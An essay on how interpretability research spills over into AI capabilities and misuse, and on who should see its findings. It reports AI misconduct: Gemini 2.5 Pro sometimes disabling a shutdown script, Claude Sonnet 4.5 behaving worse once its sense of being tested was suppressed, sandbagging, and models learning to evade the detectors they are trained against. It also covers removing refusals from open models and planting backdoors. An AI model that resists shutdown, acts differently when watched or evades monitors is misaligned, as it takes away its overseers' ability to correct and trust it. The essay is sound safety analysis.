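Most of these gains made existing abilities more efficient or more reliable. H3, Hyena and StreamingLLM reduced the computation needed to process text, and Goodfire's probes reduced the computation needed for feedback. The gate and the registers improved performance somewhat with almost the same amount of computation. Interpretability did not clearly give the most capable general systems an ability they would otherwise have lacked in any of these cases.

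People who fear loss of control can take some comfort from this, but less than it first appears, because leading companies can reinvest the savings in stronger models. Several of the gains also concern long texts, and an AI agent working for days has to keep track of a long record of its own actions.

A pattern of findings that let models run with less compute is, in principle, more worrying to people who fear misuse. But when Xiao and colleagues published StreamingLLM in 2023, the models it made more efficient were much weaker than today's. A comparable saving in 2026 would apply to open-weight models that can turn a software patch into a working attack, so the mild effects of past findings are a poor guide to the effects of the next one.

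Interpretability findings have also helped people weaken safeguards. After researchers published findings about how models represent refusal, other people released open models with the refusals removed, and many users downloaded them. Interpretability did not create this danger by itself, since OpenAI warns in its model card that determined attackers could bypass the refusals of any model whose weights are public. For someone who fears misuse, this case is probably more troubling than any of the architectures, because it needs no further engineering to have an effect, but it hardly affects whether alignment keeps pace with frontier capabilities.

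### Has interpretability had almost no effect on capabilities?

In an online debate not long after Hyena appeared, one defender of transparency research, another name for interpretability, said it had produced almost no side effects on AI capabilities and challenged critics to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. Another participant named Hyena, provided it performed as well as its paper claimed.

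Potts gave a fuller answer in August 2025, in a list of improvements that includes H3 and a related model called BASED, register tokens, work on attention sinks, and better methods for steering a model through its activations. His oldest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to and used it to find a classifier that beat the existing record. Barez and colleagues recount that the resulting pictures showed early layers detecting edges and deeper layers responding to more complex patterns.

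The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a contribution from interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis by engineers who would not call themselves interpretability researchers, and he argues that all major innovations depend on extensive study of how networks learn and behave. If that is interpretability, its effect on capabilities is enormous, but his claim is then little evidence about the research that safety teams do. The challenge sets a much stricter standard. H3 and Hyena do not meet it because the models were small and Hyena set records only among designs without standard attention. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier and the registers come closest, and both are from computer vision.

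"Almost none" was therefore a fair description of the public evidence on leading language models when the defender wrote it, but too strong for the field as a whole. The claim has since become harder to support, because a major developer now ships models with an attention gate that came partly from research on attention sinks, and Goodfire has developed a training method that uses probes.

The defender also suggested settling such arguments by measuring both safety and general ability before and after each intervention. Goodfire's system would pass, because hallucinations fell and the benchmark scores held up. But this test covers only the model in the experiment, not what other developers could do with feedback at a ninetieth of the price.

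Potts sees less progress on safety than on capabilities. He wrote that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that safety gains seemed to come mostly from testing behaviour and adjusting training. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, engineers noticed this in its behaviour and fixed it without any mechanistic analysis, "as far as the public knows". Soares and Bushnaq would expect this difference between capabilities and safety. But it only weakly supports their view, because it is much easier to show that a benchmark score improved than that an accident was prevented. Potts also wrote before Anthropic's tool for reading activations, which revealed that models were registering that they were being tested.

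### What the public record cannot show

The largest gap in the evidence is at the leading companies, which keep many of their training methods secret. Some of them employ interpretability researchers. Outsiders know about the extra term in gpt-oss because OpenAI released the weights and described the design. They don't know whether OpenAI's closed models use the same term, or whether an internal interpretability finding has ever changed how a company trains its best model. Any spillover that advanced the frontier would probably have happened at these companies, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

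The need for large-scale computing creates a similar blind spot. The gated-attention paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to Alibaba Cloud, the award committee expected the method to be widely adopted and noted that the work required industrial-scale computing. An academic group with the same idea could not have shown that it worked on a 15-billion-parameter model.

Published papers can also exaggerate the role of interpretability. Researchers who build a successful model may credit the work that inspired them, but those who draw on interpretability without success often publish nothing. Nobody knows what share of findings lead to an improvement. A paper can also make a design look like the logical result of an insight when its developers tried many things and kept what worked.

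Several of these advances might have come anyway, because the ideas behind them already existed. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that Clark and colleagues had interpreted concentrated attention as a way of doing nothing before anyone wrote about sinks. Others had proposed changing the attention formula, and Bondarenko and colleagues had tried gates. Because so many people were close to the same solution, the Qwen team probably brought it forward by months rather than years.

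Registers, by contrast, suggest that interpretability may save time by showing which problem an existing idea can solve. Burtsev and colleagues proposed the same kind of extra token in 2020 to improve translation, but the reason vision models needed it wasn't clear until Darcet and colleagues diagnosed the problem three years later.

A participant in another online debate about the field argued that if there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more is worth little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be worth a great deal if there are few. This would make the typical spillover less harmful than its measured gain suggests. The argument applies best to frontier companies, which have many other techniques to choose from. A small developer with less money for experiments has fewer alternatives, so a published shortcut may save it more time.

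## What to publish, and to whom

The harm a published finding does depends on who can use it. People who fear loss of control worry most about a leading AI company, which has the computing power and staff to use the finding in its next model. That model may be the first one people can't correct. People who fear misuse worry about the wider public, since a large audience can include someone planning mass harm. They see a company that guards its weights and watches for abuse as a fairly safe reader.

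People who fear misuse and people who fear loss of control can reach opposite conclusions about who should see the same paper. Suppose a team works out which parts of a company's closed model produce its refusals. Publishing the result would hardly advance the frontier, so someone who fears only loss of control has little reason to object. Someone who fears misuse would send it only to the company. Now suppose the team finds a change to training that saves computing power only in the largest runs. Small groups can't use it, so someone who fears only misuse has little reason to hide it. Someone who fears loss of control would want above all to keep it from the company.

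Publishing a finding also gives it to AI companies, but a team can share it with one company without making it public. Sharing with a single careful company is therefore a real compromise for people who fear misuse, but a poor one for people who fear loss of control. If the team tells only one leading company about the finding that cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.2, and that company keeps it secret, the frontier still moves forward by 29 days, but followers don't get the saving. For Ben, who gives a day at the frontier and a day of diffusion equal weight, the expected harm falls from 72 to 23. For Anna, who thinks a day at the frontier is ten times as harmful, it falls only from 136 to 87.

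The positions swap if the leading companies already use the technique in secret, because publication then tells only their followers anything new.

A company judged careful also has to stay careful for years. Employees move to other companies, thieves steal files, and a company that keeps its weights private today may release them later.

### A closed network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares responds to the danger at the frontier by proposing a network that spans companies. Its members would study modern AI systems, share everything with each other and commit not to use what they learn to advance the frontier. He admits that this would slow research down. He also accepts that open publication could in principle both shorten the time available and improve the odds of success, though he suspects that it doesn't in practice.

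He wants the field to stop publishing openly only once it starts to produce serious capability gains. That moment is hard to recognise in time, and researchers can't take back what they have already published.

A commenter on Soares's post listed what such a network would need: confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, shared security levels, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter expected these measures to make research less efficient and saw no solution that would slow it less. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers who hold back will be the ones who worry about alignment, so the fastest progress will come from teams that like to share and assume alignment will need no special effort.

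An internal policy published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, shows how closed sharing can work within one organisation. The company classed projects as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only certain groups could know about a private one. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The policy applied only to information that could speed up the arrival of very capable AI. Its examples concern training networks faster, and they include even revealing that Conjecture was interested in a technique others had already published, because that interest would attract attention. The policy would not have covered a finding that helped people misuse a model without making it more capable.

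Conjecture also calculated how quickly secrecy breaks down as a group grows. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. A network across several organisations would be larger, and with 300 members who are each 99% reliable, the chance that nobody leaks anything is about 5%.

This makes a permanent secret seem unachievable, but people who fear loss of control mainly want time. A private network that leaks a finding after two years has still delayed frontier developers' use of it by two years, unless someone else discovers it first. The delay is also valuable to researchers concerned about misuse if defenders use it to fix the vulnerabilities the finding exposes.

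### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) proposed a less drastic arrangement in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify a network's internal mechanisms. They wrote the post partly because of H3, the language model design that drew on induction heads. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* wrote that safety researchers on Twitter were worried that interpretability had produced a capabilities advance, but didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much.

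Under differential publishing, researchers choose the audience of each result by how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan describe four audiences of increasing size:

- a small circle of trusted people who receive a private document;
- readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, public websites where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment;
- academics who read preprints;
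- the wider and more mixed audience of a major conference.

The order isn't strict, because a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than a conference paper.

The argument for sharing research narrowly is that its benefits and harms come from different readers. Hobbhahn and Chan think that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, and a private document can reach that community. Most people in a large machine-learning audience are trying to improve capabilities or have careers that reward them for it. The benefits that wide publication adds are mainly recruits, academic reputation and criticism from outsiders.

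Hobbhahn and Chan advise the most caution with basic insights into how networks work, since these can lead to new designs or training methods. They consider detection techniques such as probes less risky, and another example of a known kind of mechanism hardly risky. This ranking makes sense if the worry is frontier progress, but less sense if it is misuse, because an attacker who knows what a probe detects can look for requests that don't trigger it. Their list of possible harms doesn't include attackers.

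They also warn that a few findings will account for most of the good and most of the harm. Their example is a breakthrough on superposition, the way a network stores more concepts than it has units to represent them. It could greatly improve people's ability to read a model, but might also cut the compute transformers need by a factor of ten. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, a tenfold saving in training would bring the frontier forward by a year and diffusion forward by just over two years. A team that has published five minor results without causing harm has therefore learned little about whether to publish a major one.

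Loss-of-control researchers have a further reason to keep some work private, even when it doesn't improve capabilities. If a company knows every published test for deception, it may train its models until they pass, and the models may still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some tests in reserve, and add that future models will probably be able to read about how people check them. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn to store information in forms that researchers can't read with known techniques.

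Hobbhahn now runs a version of this scheme at Apollo Research, which he directs and which tests AI models for deception. The security policy he helped write addresses both the risk that criminals could exploit Apollo's work on dangerous abilities and the risk that basic insights could speed up AI without a matching gain in safety. Every new project starts as secret, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) kept these rules. They suit an organisation that handles other companies' confidential models, but an academic group that needs publications to get funding would find them much harder to follow.

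### What other researchers replied

Hobbhahn and Chan asked for and published other researchers' views. Soares repeated his wish for a closed community. A respondent named Richard thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research was clearly good, and suspected that most objections came from a moral rule against helping capabilities rather than an estimate of the consequences.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also opposed secrecy. He thought alignment probably depends on getting good at interpretability, and that the field is still bad at it and needs many more people, including academics excited about capabilities. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought less direct effects, such as someone later building on a basic insight, were too hard to predict,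 and that worrying about them would paralyse the field.

Nanda's question is an easy test to apply, but a lot of research would pass it. The work on induction heads would pass because it taught people a great deal about language models, even though he mentions induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concern him.

Stephen Casper objected to treating interpretability as a special case, because he saw the same risk in any basic research on how networks learn. He also observed that most methods for making a network more interpretable make it perform worse, and he thought it especially important to publish those methods. His observation about performance was reasonable in 2023, though he noted exceptions. Register tokens and the attention gate are more recent exceptions, since both made a model's attention cleaner and improved its results.

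Casper and Nanda agreed that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing, which means the decision has to be made at the start of a project. Bushnaq, who expects deep understanding to bring large capability gains, was more concerned about what happens when such work succeeds. Researchers in different organisations had no trusted way to discuss a dangerous insight, so he wanted them to begin with informal promises of confidentiality. Setting up the arrangements later would take time when they had the least to spare.

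The best argument for openness in the comments is that a paper should speed up interpretability by a larger percentage than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. If alignment research and dangerous AI are both ten years from completion, a paper that speeds up alignment by 1% and capabilities by 0.1% would bring the completion of alignment research about 36 days closer and dangerous AI about 4 days closer.

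It is uncertain whether real papers have proportions like these. One commenter argued that understanding a network helps people align it about as much as it helps them make it more capable, and that researchers often won't know which use gained more until years after publication. Another called Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which includes induction heads, great research that probably shouldn't have been made public. This surprised Nanda, since such papers attract researchers who then do useful safety work.

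One commenter in the discussion called Anthropic the biggest publisher of interpretability research and suspected that its interpretability team felt considerable pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities. Another thought the team chose its research directions almost freely. In either case, researchers worried about loss of control most fear findings reaching a leading AI developer, and such a developer may already have the finding before anyone decides whether to publish it. Keeping it secret then withholds it from rival companies, but also from outside safety researchers.

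### Withholding what attackers could use

A misuse researcher can often publish most of a result and hold back one part. Goodfire did this with Ember, a tool that lets users find a model's features (internal patterns that stand for concepts) and turn them up or down. Before releasing Ember, the company removed features connected with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filters what users type and what the model answers. Safety researchers can ask for access to the removed features, which they may need to find out how a model fails.

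This is narrow sharing aimed at the public. It doesn't restrain leading companies, because they can build their own versions of the tool. It also protects only the service that Goodfire runs. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and knows the method can search for the same features themselves, so filtering works best while the search still takes skill or money.

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues similarly advise researchers to weigh the harm that publishing a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour could do, and sometimes to leave it unpublished. They say researchers who find how a deployed model fails should work with its developer to fix the problem before releasing the details. They also advise developers to use several independent safeguards and to test them on the assumption that attackers know exactly how the safeguards work.

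That procedure resembles the way security researchers report software flaws, and it depends on a developer who can fix the problem. The owner of a closed model can change it for every user at once, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, the choice is therefore between publishing the details and keeping them private for as long as anyone uses the model.

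Some methods are hard to split into a safe part and a dangerous part. Knowledge editing, for example, changes the weights where a model stores a particular fact, so that the model gives a different answer. Barez and colleagues point out that the same edit can remove a false belief or plant one, and that more precise methods make planted falsehoods harder to notice. They propose controlling who can alter a deployed model and keeping records of the changes. They don't think the possibility of abuse justifies restricting interpretability research in general, since open work lets others repeat experiments and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

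### The costs of secrecy

Closed research has fewer contributors. Hobbhahn and Chan note that newcomers and people without the right contacts never see documents that circulate in small groups. Academics need publications to build a career, so a field that publishes little will struggle to recruit them. A commenter who teaches mathematics at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit academics aggressively. The commenter conceded that they would be drawn to work with uses in both safety and capabilities, but argued that even this would be an improvement because many already publish capabilities research.

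Secrecy also makes results harder to check, and interpretability results need a lot of checking. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how the networks performed these operations. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. It took three groups to get that far, even though the networks were tiny and researchers could study them in full.

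Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe another case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third study showed that each was partly right but that their methods were too different to compare. If only one of the first two teams had studied the behaviour, and in secret, its colleagues might have accepted a partial answer as complete. This is especially worrying for loss-of-control researchers, because a mistaken conclusion that a model isn't deceptive could persuade a company to deploy it.

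The third cost is worse tools, because a closed group has fewer people to use them and report what goes wrong.

Supporters of openness sometimes add that capability gains from interpretability should at least produce models that people understand better. This is only partly reassuring because, as one commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post replied, a company can assemble a powerful system from well-understood parts and still not understand the whole.

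Secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts. Withholding a description of a weak safeguard for three months, while a company repairs it, excludes few contributors and delays little checking. Keeping a whole line of research secret for years excludes many more people and delays much more checking. The misuse argument usually calls for the short delay and Soares's argument for the long one, so the two differ in how much harm the secrecy does as well as in who may see the work.

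### A plan to publish almost everything

So far, the fear of losing control of AI has been a reason to withhold insights that could advance the frontier, and the fear of misuse has been a reason to withhold things from the public. But either fear can also be a reason for openness. The most radical proposal for openness comes from people who fear loss of control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which is about models that anyone can download, argues that making them safer requires openness in research methods and evaluations as well as in weights.

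The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until about 2040. The plan mainly aims to prevent loss of control and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Yet he wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

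Under this "total research transparency", almost all algorithms, code and experiments at the frontier would become public at once. Weights, activations and part of the training data would stay in a database that no human could view directly. Anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models. An outside interpretability researcher could therefore study a frontier model without having a copy of it.

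To make the weights harder to steal, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, with a public record of everything sent. At that speed, a 1.5-terabyte model, such as a compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro, would take more than 17 days to get out even if nothing else used the connection. Keeping the weights secure is also the plan's concession to the misuse argument, since theft would immediately put a dangerous model in other hands.

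The first argument for publishing the rest is that companies would have less reason to look for better algorithms. At present, a company that discovers one gains a lead over its rivals, but it would gain none if everyone saw the discovery at once. The AI Futures Project gives the example of models that would reason in a form people can't read. Companies might develop these now for fear that a competitor will do so first. With full transparency, each company could see that nobody else was trying.

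Openness would also let outsiders judge whether a model is safe. Otherwise, governments would depend on a few officials and on employees of the companies they regulate, and those employees have a conflict of interest. Openness would let many more alignment researchers work with the latest models, and would make it much harder for a company to train a hidden loyalty into its AI.

The largest cost is that secret projects could read everything too. The AI Futures Project compared three arrangements and gave very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to such projects:

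| Arrangement | What leaves the research centres | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports with sensitive parts removed, and researchers who go home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished weights for use elsewhere; researchers stay inside and can't communicate out | About 14% |

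Even full publication leaks only some progress, because part of it consists of things like huge datasets, which are harder to pass on than an idea. Filtering what is published still leaks almost half, because researchers can remember an algorithm. Moving from filtered to total transparency therefore adds only 20 percentage points to the share that leaks, and the AI Futures Project considers better regulation worth that increase. Reducing the share to 14% would mean confining researchers to the site and relying on auditors confined with them.

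Covert projects would have little computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power before the deal began without giving the United States clear proof of it. But a published method that made training ten times as efficient would let a project with 1% of the world's AI computing power do what used to take 10%. A new network design would spread easily, and successful interpretability research could produce one if Bushnaq is right about what deep understanding would reveal.

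The plan's main safeguard is to stop people from developing such methods and to let most progress come from more computing power. That requires quick agreement about what to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes a scene set in 2031 in which a Chinese company gets early results on AI that keeps learning on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once and begin a frantic debate. According to the critique, the plan gives the two governments no procedure for settling such a dispute. By the time they settled it, researchers on a covert project would have read the results too.

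A commenter on the launch post wanted nearly the opposite policy, with legal limits on spreading advanced AI knowledge like those on nuclear weapons. Without them, the commenter expected someone to publish an algorithm good enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Someone defending the plan replied that restricting what researchers may discuss would probably make the public worse at judging AI's risks. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm, since each could then use it without the other finding out.

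*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) supports the idea from experience. Cotra ran the work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which the evaluators had to send companies a fixed list of questions, each obviously connected to misalignment. They couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see all the information. When the group could talk to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many points the group had missed. A friend compared the exercise to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the plans.

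Cotra nevertheless calls total transparency "a very tall order", because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system in which independent auditors work inside companies, but warns that anything less than full transparency will make AI systems harder to trust.

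Another weakness, according to the AI Futures Project, is that a company unable to hide its results may avoid research that could make it look bad, such as a search for deception in its own models. This would harm interpretability more than most fields.

Plan A doesn't show that an interpretability team should publish everything today. Its argument about incentives works only if all the leading companies publish and governments limit how fast they advance. A team that publishes alone gives racing companies a useful insight and learns none of their secrets in return. A single team can still benefit from outside checking, but the dangers that worry Soares also apply.

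### Four findings judged both ways

The table applies each argument to four findings that are already public, as if a team had just made them and there were no agreement between governments. Under Plan A, most entries in the loss-of-control column would change to "publish".

| Finding | If loss of control is the main fear | If misuse is the main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, which helped others design H3 and Hyena | **Share narrowly**, with safety researchers. They can build on it, but a leading company could use it to design better models. | **Publish.** It doesn't help anyone abuse an existing model, and others must design and train new models before it saves any computing power. |
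| The attention gate in Qwen's models | **Withhold.** A leading company could add it to its next model, and it does little for oversight. | **Share narrowly**, with companies that guard their weights. Publication would also improve models that anyone can download. |
| Goodfire's use of probes as rewards | **Share narrowly**, with researchers who can test whether models learn to fool the probes. Cheap feedback might also train stronger research skills. | **Publish.** It reduces false statements and doesn't help anyone get past a refusal. |
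| How open-weight models represent refusal | **Publish.** Removing refusals doesn't make the best models more capable, and outsiders can check the analysis. | **Withhold** where refusals still work. Users can delete them, and developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. |

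## Which interpretability work to do

By the time a team decides who may see a finding, it has spent months on the work, several people know the result, and another group may be about to discover the same thing. Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper both think that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing, so for them choosing the right project matters more than deciding who sees the results. Nanda thinks the team could have spent its time on something with a clearer benefit for alignment. Casper worries about misuse and copycats, and thinks people who take on risky work should not stand to profit from it.

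When a team starts a project, it usually knows what question the project will answer and who would want the answer, though it can't predict every consequence. The work on induction heads was meant to explain how transformers work, and other people used it to design faster models. The weighted sum of harms from frontier acceleration and diffusion leaves out a project's benefit, so the team has to estimate that too. A project that brings dangerous systems five days closer may still be worthwhile if it shortens the research that alignment needs by fifty days.

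### Hidden motives and harmful requests

People who fear loss of control want to know why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a leading model that puts a security hole into important monitoring code. If the model was scheming, its developer should raise the alarm and look for a thorough solution, but a smaller fix may be enough if it was confused.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes an easier case that the team practised on. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When told that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so the team never had to examine its activations.

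Anthropic did have to look inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction could itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour if the pattern also contained concepts related to misalignment, but the DeepMind team doubts that this happened.

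Anthropic's interpretability team now gives such work a high priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

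Investigating an agent's failures can also contribute to capabilities. Learning why an agent lost track of a ten-hour task could help a company build a more capable one, whereas the reason it concealed something is mainly useful to the people who oversee it. Someone who fears loss of control would therefore prioritize studying failures of honesty over failures of competence, even when both come from the same records.

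People who fear misuse worry more about the user than about the model's motives, so they favour monitors that recognise requests for help with an attack. Probes suit this job because they reuse calculations the model has already made, and so take much less computation than running a second language model on every request.

A monitor also has to avoid disrupting ordinary users. Nanda said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that academic papers often fail to check this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every ten million requests are harmful, and that a probe catches 95% of those but also flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company can't block all of these users, so it needs a slower and more accurate check for flagged requests.

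Training a probe requires labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of attack. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to do without them by selecting individual neurons based on what activated each one and how it affected the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A small developer could use them as a stopgap while it collects the data to train a classifier.

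### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Developers also try to prevent misuse by removing dangerous knowledge from the model with "unlearning", which is extra training meant to make the model forget a subject. They usually test the result by asking the model questions about the subject and counting its correct answers.

Shone and Dunlap looked inside publicly available models that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested lowered the models' scores on questions about this knowledge but seem to have left it in the weights. The study covers one subject and a limited set of methods, so it doesn't show that removal is impossible.

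Hidden knowledge is most dangerous in an open-weight model. If a developer releases a model's weights because it scored badly on dangerous questions, anyone who downloads the model can spend months looking for dangerous knowledge that remains in it. For someone who fears misuse, a reliable way to check for leftover knowledge before release is therefore among the most useful things interpretability could provide. A method for recovering that knowledge from models that are already public would take similar skills but mostly help attackers.

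The finding also matters to people who fear loss of control, because it shows that a model can fail a test of knowledge it still has. A misaligned model might fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and its developer would then underestimate its abilities. DeepMind's team thinks that methods based on a model's internals may work well for detecting sandbagging.

### Projects that serve both

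Improving probes is the clearest case of work that reduces the risks of both misuse and misalignment. A company can train one probe to detect requests for malware and another to detect deception by the model, and run both in the same way. DeepMind's team says practice on near-term misuse has already produced useful lessons about how to improve them. Nanda adds that a company already running one probe will accept a second more readily than a whole new system.

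Audits for planted behaviour also help against both misalignment and misuse. A malicious employee could plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. An auditor could use much the same method to look for unwanted behaviour that nobody planted, although Shone and Dunlap tested it on models that people had deliberately altered.

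Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text is useful to outside auditors too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that AI agents with the tool can sometimes work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data, which outsiders rarely have. They also released their code, along with trained versions of the tool for popular open-weight models.

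Other projects reduce one danger and increase the other. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests testing ways to extract a model's secrets by trying to get harmful knowledge out of a model that reliably refuses to give it. This is good practice for questioning a deceptive model, but any method that works is also a new way around refusals. Researchers can avoid most of this conflict by giving a model a harmless secret and trying to extract that. This test is somewhat less realistic, because a planted secret may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

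### Nearer goals

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works and adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. A project now needs a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on today's models that stands in for a problem they expect with future ones. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit, often two weeks, and then check whether they have learned anything they can test.

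The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. The team spent much of its time on them in 2024. It measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the activations, and learned little about whether they were useful. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from the features would handle unfamiliar data better than other detectors, but this proved mostly false. The features did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for.

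Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey says it now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

This probably reduces one kind of spillover. Soares and Bushnaq expect the largest capability gains to come from deep understanding, and a team content with partial understanding is less likely to discover a much better network design. But Bushnaq also thinks that reliably detecting deception requires deep understanding. The DeepMind team concedes that explaining individual misdeeds doesn't show what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceptive.

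One critic of the pragmatic approach complained that large parts of the safety field no longer try to solve misalignment, and argued that great discoveries come from open-ended curiosity. Another participant replied that such curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Others thought many partial measures could greatly reduce the risk without a complete solution.

Partial measures are easier to justify for misuse than for misalignment. A monitor that stops nine in ten attackers prevents a lot of harm. If a model can escape human control in a single attempt, a monitor that misses one attempt in ten is much less reassuring. The monitor would still help if the model had to try several times, because catching it once could persuade the developer to shut it down.

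### Screening projects by their scores

A funder who prefers a simple rule to judgement could compare safety and general ability before and after the work, the test already suggested for settling arguments about spillover. Following Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, the funder would favour work that raises the safety score but leaves general ability about the same.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), for example, report both kinds of score in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They built AI agents that each try to fix one of ten problems, such as deception or flattery. An agent proposes a training method, trains a model with it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checks the scores and tries again. The best methods greatly reduced the problems and largely preserved general ability. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to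 eight hours each.

The rule ignores cost, which is a serious flaw. Suppose a new training method raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 75, leaves its general ability at 80 and needs half as much computing power. The method would pass easily, but at the illustrative growth rates used earlier, halving the cost of training would bring the frontier forward by 110 days and diffusion forward by 230 days.

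Funders can correct for this by asking researchers to run the new method again with the original budget. If general ability then rises from 80 to 84, a leading company could gain those four points. Funders should also ask how much it now costs to reach the old score of 80, since this is what matters to a developer with little money. They should check the cost of running the finished model separately.

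Even with these additions, the rule works only for projects that change a model. A paper that describes how a model produces refusals changes no scores, yet it may help someone remove the refusals. Chen and colleagues' agents are also a difficult case. The models they trained satisfy the rule, but the agents' method of proposing, training and checking doesn't require a safety score as its target, so someone could give them a test of hacking ability instead.

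A strict version of the rule would also reject good work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that safety research which doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety research, because a model that does what people want is a better product. He would ask whether a project advances safety more than capabilities. That is a better question, but benchmark scores can't fully answer it. A ten-point gain in honesty and a five-point gain in programming ability have no common unit, and someone who fears loss of control would consider the programming gain more harmful than someone who fears misuse of cheaper models would.

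### Training on what the tools detect

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether to use interpretability to train models as well as to check them afterwards. Goodfire, for example, has used rewards from probes to train a model to make fewer false statements. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that the same understanding that reveals a fault should let developers repair it. Before OpenAI released an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT, its expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt "off". Goodfire thinks better tools might have let them trace that impression to a cause.

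The standard objection is that a tool stops working once developers train against it. Safety researchers sometimes call such training "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the danger that, when developers penalise the bad thoughts they detect in a model, the model learns to have the same thoughts in a form the detector can't see.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 100 models are deceptive and that a detector catches 18 of them with no false alarms. If developers use it only as a final check and discard the models it catches, 82 remain, two of them deceptive. If they instead train all 100 models until the detector finds nothing, some of the 20 may become honest, but others may only learn to avoid detection. In the worst case, all 20 are still deceptive and the developers can no longer use the detector to tell them from the honest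 models.

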